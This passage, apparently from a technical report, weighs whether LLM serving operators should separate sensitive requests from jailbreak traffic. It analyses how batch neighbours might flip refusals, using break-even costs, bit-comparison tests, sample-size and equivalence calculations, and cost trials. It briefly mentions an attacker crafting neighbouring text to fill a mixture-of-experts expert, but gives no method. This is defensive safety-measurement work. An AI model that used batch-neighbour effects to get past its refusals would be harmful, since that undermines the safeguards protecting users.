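where N · s · δ is, as before, the number of unsafe answers that separation prevents, and h is the harm from one of them. On the right are the costs of delay (D), extra hardware (W), labelling errors (E) and upkeep (U), over the same period and in the same units. Even if the inequality holds, the operator should prefer a cheaper remedy that prevents the same answers.

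The variable s is the share of sensitive requests that the router spares from jailbreak-like neighbours, minus the share it mistakenly puts beside them. If the second share is larger, s is negative and no value of δ or h can justify the scheme. Because s already includes these mistakes, E covers only the other effects of wrong labels, such as slower answers.

The harm h varies most. Telling a suicidal person a lethal dose is far worse than repeating a popular misconception. In the composition experiment, Banterhearts Research Lab's per-task rates suggest that the small net difference between jailbreak and benign neighbours came from TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions. An operator should therefore estimate δ and h separately for each kind of request and add up the results.

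### A million sensitive requests

If the observed difference of 0.07 percentage points is accurate, perfect separation would prevent about 700 unsafe answers per million sensitive requests. The 95 per cent interval ranges from 3,000 additional unsafe answers to 4,400 prevented, so the true effect could be zero. If only 22.1 per cent of runs had their intended neighbours, the estimate rises to 3,200 prevented and the upper end to 20,000.

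All these figures assume that, without separation, every other request in a sensitive request's batch would be a jailbreak. If jailbreaks make up 0.5 per cent of traffic, only 14 per cent of requests in batches of 32 would share a batch with at least one jailbreak. The table shows how much this matters. It omits the correction for missed neighbours and assumes that separation costs $20,000 per million sensitive requests and that the router makes no mistakes.

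| Exposure without separation | Answers prevented at 0.07 points | Break-even harm per answer | Answers prevented at 0.44 points | Break-even harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbours are jailbreaks | 700 | $28 | 4,400 | $5 |
| 14% have a jailbreak neighbour, and one is enough | 100 | $200 | 620 | $32 |
| 0.5% of neighbours are jailbreaks, and harm grows with their share | 4 | $5,600 | 22 | $910 |

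Differences in exposure alone change the break-even point 200-fold. It makes sense to measure exposure first, because an operator can do so from batch logs and a sample of labelled traffic, without testing refusals.

### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

An experiment's estimate of δ depends on its mix of prompts, because some kinds of prompt are much easier to flip than others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four models, varying the temperature and random seed. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of a model's 20 answers received the same label. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 89 per cent of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Most of this instability comes from random sampling, but prompts near the boundary are also the ones a neighbour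 could most easily flip.

Suppose jailbreak neighbours raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1 percentage point on copyright requests and by 0.05 points on everything else. The average increase, δ, would be 0.17 points on a benchmark with 13 per cent copyright requests, which is about the share in Larsen's set. It would be 0.06 points on a service where copyright requests make up 1 per cent of sensitive requests.

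Larsen also found that prompts with several sentences were less stable, while those with words such as "bomb" were more stable. Benchmark prompts are often short and blunt, but a real question about an overdose may be indirect and come late in a long conversation. Kadadekar says the batching studies measure how sensitive answers are to serving conditions, not harm in deployed traffic. To estimate that harm, an operator would have to sample its own conversations, with suitable privacy controls, and weight each category by its share of traffic.

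### Comparing bits before counting refusals

In theory, a dense model's output for one request should stay bit-for-bit identical when the text of other requests in the batch changes, as long as the batch keeps its shape. An operator can check this by comparing the outputs, without judging any answers.

Xin and colleagues use a similar check for batch invariance. They run a request at temperature zero in a reference batch, run it again under another condition, and compare the bits of the first 16 log-probabilities in its output. This reveals differences too small to change the chosen token. Of their 26 comparisons, 14 change the other requests in the batch, 4 move the request to another row, 6 change how much of its prompt is already cached, and 2 change nothing.

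To test whether separate routing is justified, the operator would run a target request in a batch with benign requests, then run it again with jailbreaks of the same length in their place. The other requests would all generate a fixed number of tokens, so that refused jailbreaks don't leave the batch early. The operator would then compare the target's whole output between the two runs.

Suppose none of 3,000 pairs differ. If the true rate of differences is p, the chance of seeing none in n pairs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, so the upper limit here is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A refusal cannot flip unless some bits change, so δ must also be below 0.1 percentage points for requests like those tested.

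The test needs repeated runs of identical batches as a control, because some attention software produces varying results even then. It provides little evidence about neighbouring requests that an attacker has carefully designed, such as the text that Hayes and colleagues used to fill an expert. It also excludes effects of length, which an operator can control without a safety classifier. A model with capped experts or a batch-wide 8-bit scale will probably fail the test, and then only a refusal experiment can show whether the differences matter.

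### The decisive experiment

Each target prompt should run once among benign fillers and once among jailbreak fillers, with the same batch size, prompt lengths, output lengths and arrival times. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests choosing jailbreaks that match the benign set in length. Some of the benign fillers should be sensitive questions, since a protected pool would contain many of them. The number of jailbreaks should vary from one to the whole batch, to show which row of the break-even table applies.

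The serving software has to log which requests are in each pass. The lab estimates that this would take a few hundred lines of code in vLLM, and it would consider a null result much stronger if more than 80 per cent of runs were confirmed. The main analysis should still include every run in its assigned group, because dropping unconfirmed runs could bias the result towards prompts with long answers.

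The experiment should cover a large dense model and a large mixture-of-experts model, using the operator's own number format and GPU layout. Batches should hold 32 to 256 requests, as in production.

The comparison should also use the service's normal sampling settings. In Larsen's tests at temperature 1, 12.6 to 23.6 per cent of prompts changed label at least once across five seeds, depending on the model, compared with 4.9 to 12.0 per cent at temperature zero. Using the same seed in both conditions would remove much of this noise, because the two runs would draw the same random numbers and differ only where the probabilities had shifted.

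**Controls.** Running each target request twice with different benign fillers shows how often answers change for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Repeating both main conditions with batch-invariant kernels shows whether invariance removes the effect. The experiment also needs a positive control, because a null result means little if the experiment could not have detected an effect. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, calls this problem a lack of assay sensitivity. A mixture-of-experts model with tight limits on expert capacity would work as the control, since its outputs should change with the other text in the batch.

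The noise in an automated judge's labels can exceed the effect being measured. Larsen found 154 prompts for which a Qwen model gave five identical answers at temperature zero, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them. Across all temperatures, the judge labelled the two answers differently in 3.61 per cent of pairs of identical Qwen answers. Identical texts should therefore receive one shared label. Two people who don't know which fillers were present should read every pair whose labels differ, plus a sample of the rest to catch changes the judge missed.

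### How many pairs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired comparisons. When flips are rare, it reduces to

n = 7.85 · d / Δ²

where d is the share of pairs that disagree, Δ is the effect to detect, and 7.85 combines the usual significance threshold with 80 per cent power. In the composition experiment, 7 of 1,404 pairs disagreed, so d is 0.5 per cent. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points then takes about 39,000 pairs. About 196 of them would disagree, and a true effect of that size would split them roughly 118 to 78. A formula for two separate groups of prompts would call for about 3 million in each.

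| Conditions for detecting a 0.1-point effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| All runs share a batch as intended, 0.5% disagree | 39,000 |
| 22.1% do, and 0.5% still disagree | 803,000 |
| 22.1% do, and disagreement falls in proportion | 178,000 |
| All do, but random sampling raises disagreement to 10% | 785,000 |

Incomplete batching increases the required sample size, which depends on the square of the measured effect, because it shrinks that effect to 0.022 points. The required sample is 803,000 if the failed runs still vary for other reasons, and 178,000 if they behave exactly alike in both conditions. In either case, fixing the batching would take less work than adding prompts. The last row uses a plausible figure for unmatched seeds, since Larsen's stability scores at temperature 1 imply that two single runs disagree on very roughly 5 to 15 per cent of prompts.

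Repeated or closely related prompts provide less information than independent ones. If each prompt appears in m batches and its results have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five batches per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, 39,000 pairs would become about 86,000. Kotawala also warns that a common misuse of sample-size calculators halves the required number of pairs. In one example, three of five methods gave 515 pairs when the correct number was 1,028.

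The choice of test matters when there are few flips. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the mid-p test has more power than the exact test, which the lab used. With five flips, all in the same direction, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 and the mid-p test gives 0.031.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that neighbours are harmless. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing. The researcher first chooses M, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out both effects above M and effects below −M. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M.

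The lab's counts give a 90 per cent interval of −0.24 to +0.38 points for the difference between jailbreak and benign neighbours. This establishes equivalence within 0.5 points, but not within 0.1 points. Correcting for the 22.1 per cent rate widens the interval to between −1.1 and +1.7 points.

If the true effect is zero and 0.5 per cent of pairs disagree, showing equivalence within 0.1 percentage points takes about 43,000 pairs. An operator only needs to rule out harm, so it can use a one-sided non-inferiority test, which takes about 31,000 pairs.

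The value of M should come from the decision rule, as the effect at which separation would just repay its cost:

M = cost / (N · s · h)

If the cost is $20,000 per million sensitive requests, s is 14 per cent and h is $100, then M is 0.14 points. Raising h to $1,000 lowers M to 0.014 points, and ruling out an effect that small takes about 1.5 million pairs. A refusal experiment therefore becomes less practical as the harm becomes more serious, and the bit comparison becomes more useful.

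Finding no flips would not rule them out. If the lab had found none in 1,404 pairs, the rule of three would still have put the upper limit on the flip rate at 0.21 per cent, or 2,100 per million. Larsen's 15 stable self-harm prompts are compatible with a true instability rate of up to 18 per cent.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering systems, points out that a study can still detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but less reliably.

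### The cost trial

The matching trial for latency would send the same recorded traffic, with the same timing, through each arrangement. It could follow the method of Xin and colleagues, who replayed 600 requests from about 160 conversations turn by turn, so that later turns could reuse cached text, and also sent 200 long documents at random intervals. They repeated the tests at several loads and reported the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of latency, taking the median of three runs.

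An operator should first compare four designs on the same number of GPUs: a shared pool, strict safety pools, looser safety pools that use ordinary requests as filler, and a shared pool with batch-invariant kernels. The operator can then add GPUs to each design until it meets the same latency target, which shows how much hardware each one needs.

For each class of request, the trial should report the median and 99th-percentile wait for the first token, including classification time, and the time per token after that. It should also report total throughput, the share of requests misrouted in each direction, and how many jailbreaks ran beside each sensitive request. That last count gives s for the decision rule.

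Measuring tail latency for a rare category of request takes a lot of traffic. If 2 per cent of requests are sensitive, a replay of 600 contains only 12 of them, far too few to measure their 99th percentile latency. To observe 100 sensitive requests slower than that percentile, the operator would have to replay about 500,000 requests.

Each arrangement also needs equally careful tuning. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, their system was 233 per cent slower with default settings than with tuned ones, a difference that could hide any effect of separation. The trial should include a burst of jailbreaks, a failed server in the smallest pool, and conversations that change category halfway through, because small pools are most likely to fail under those conditions.

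### Thresholds for action

The operator should set M and the rules below before looking at the results.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper limit for δ is below M | No action, but test again after changing the model, software or hardware |
| The interval for δ includes M | Monitor, and extend the study if the harm is serious |
| Batching changes refusals by a harmful amount, and invariant kernels remove the change | Use invariant kernels, in a separate pool if they are expensive |
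| The lower limit for δ is above M, the effect survives invariant kernels and other direct fixes, and the cost trial shows a net benefit | Separate the requests |

The lab's monitoring trigger is met when more than 75 per cent of flips are unsafe. Distinguishing a true share of 75 per cent from an even split takes about 30 flips, or roughly 4,200 prompts at the flip rate in the composition experiment. Each round should use new prompts, because the same few borderline prompts may flip every time and be mistaken for new evidence. The trigger compares batched runs with solo ones, so an operator considering separate routing should also compare runs with benign neighbours to runs with jailbreak neighbours.

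CoRun is worth including in the cost trial for an invariant pool. Zhao and colleagues report 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant inference, and CoRun best suits a busy pool in which every request needs reproducible output. Invariance also takes work to maintain. Gond and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels require maintaining a second set of GPU programs, and Detent requires engineers to write the rules for choosing kernels in its own language.

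### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary case for separation starts from the small effects that the existing experiment cannot rule out. Kadadekar accepts that such effects could matter in very high-volume or highly sensitive services. With a billion sensitive requests and full exposure, an effect of 0.001 percentage points would mean 10,000 more unsafe answers, and detecting it would take about 390 million pairs. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent, whereas an operator can always merge the pools again. Banterhearts Research Lab says a risk-averse reader could defensibly suspect that its null result hides a small but consistent decline in safety. But that suspicion rests on answers flipping to unsafe more often than to safe, which also happened with benign neighbours.

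Precaution also has to cover the mistakes that routing would introduce. Suppose that being surrounded by jailbreaks adds 2 points to the rate of unsafe answers, about the most that the corrected interval allows. With 0.5 per cent jailbreak traffic and the classifier errors assumed in the earlier comparison of pools, a million sensitive requests would produce these extra unsafe answers:

| Arrangement | If harm grows with the share of jailbreaks | If one jailbreak in a batch of 32 is enough |
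|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed | 100 | 2,800 |
| Strict pools, missed jailbreaks treated as ordinary | 320 | 1,000 |
| Strict pools, missed jailbreaks treated as sensitive | 440 | 4,400 |
| Jailbreak-like requests confined to a tenth of servers, with ordinary filler | 50 | 800 |

Assuming a larger δ multiplies every number in the table equally, so greater concern about neighbouring requests does not make strict pools a better choice. Strict pools help only if a single jailbreak is enough to do harm, which nobody has established. Even the looser design requires a classifier and a router.

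An operator who wants to act now can close accounts that flood the service, check answers before users see them, or adopt invariant kernels where the slowdown is small. These measures are useful even if δ is zero. Temporary separation is easiest to defend when engineers have confirmed with a bit comparison that neighbours' content affects the output, they can't fix the cause immediately, and jailbreak traffic is unusually heavy. Even then, the looser design is the safer choice, and the operator should remove it once the cause is fixed.
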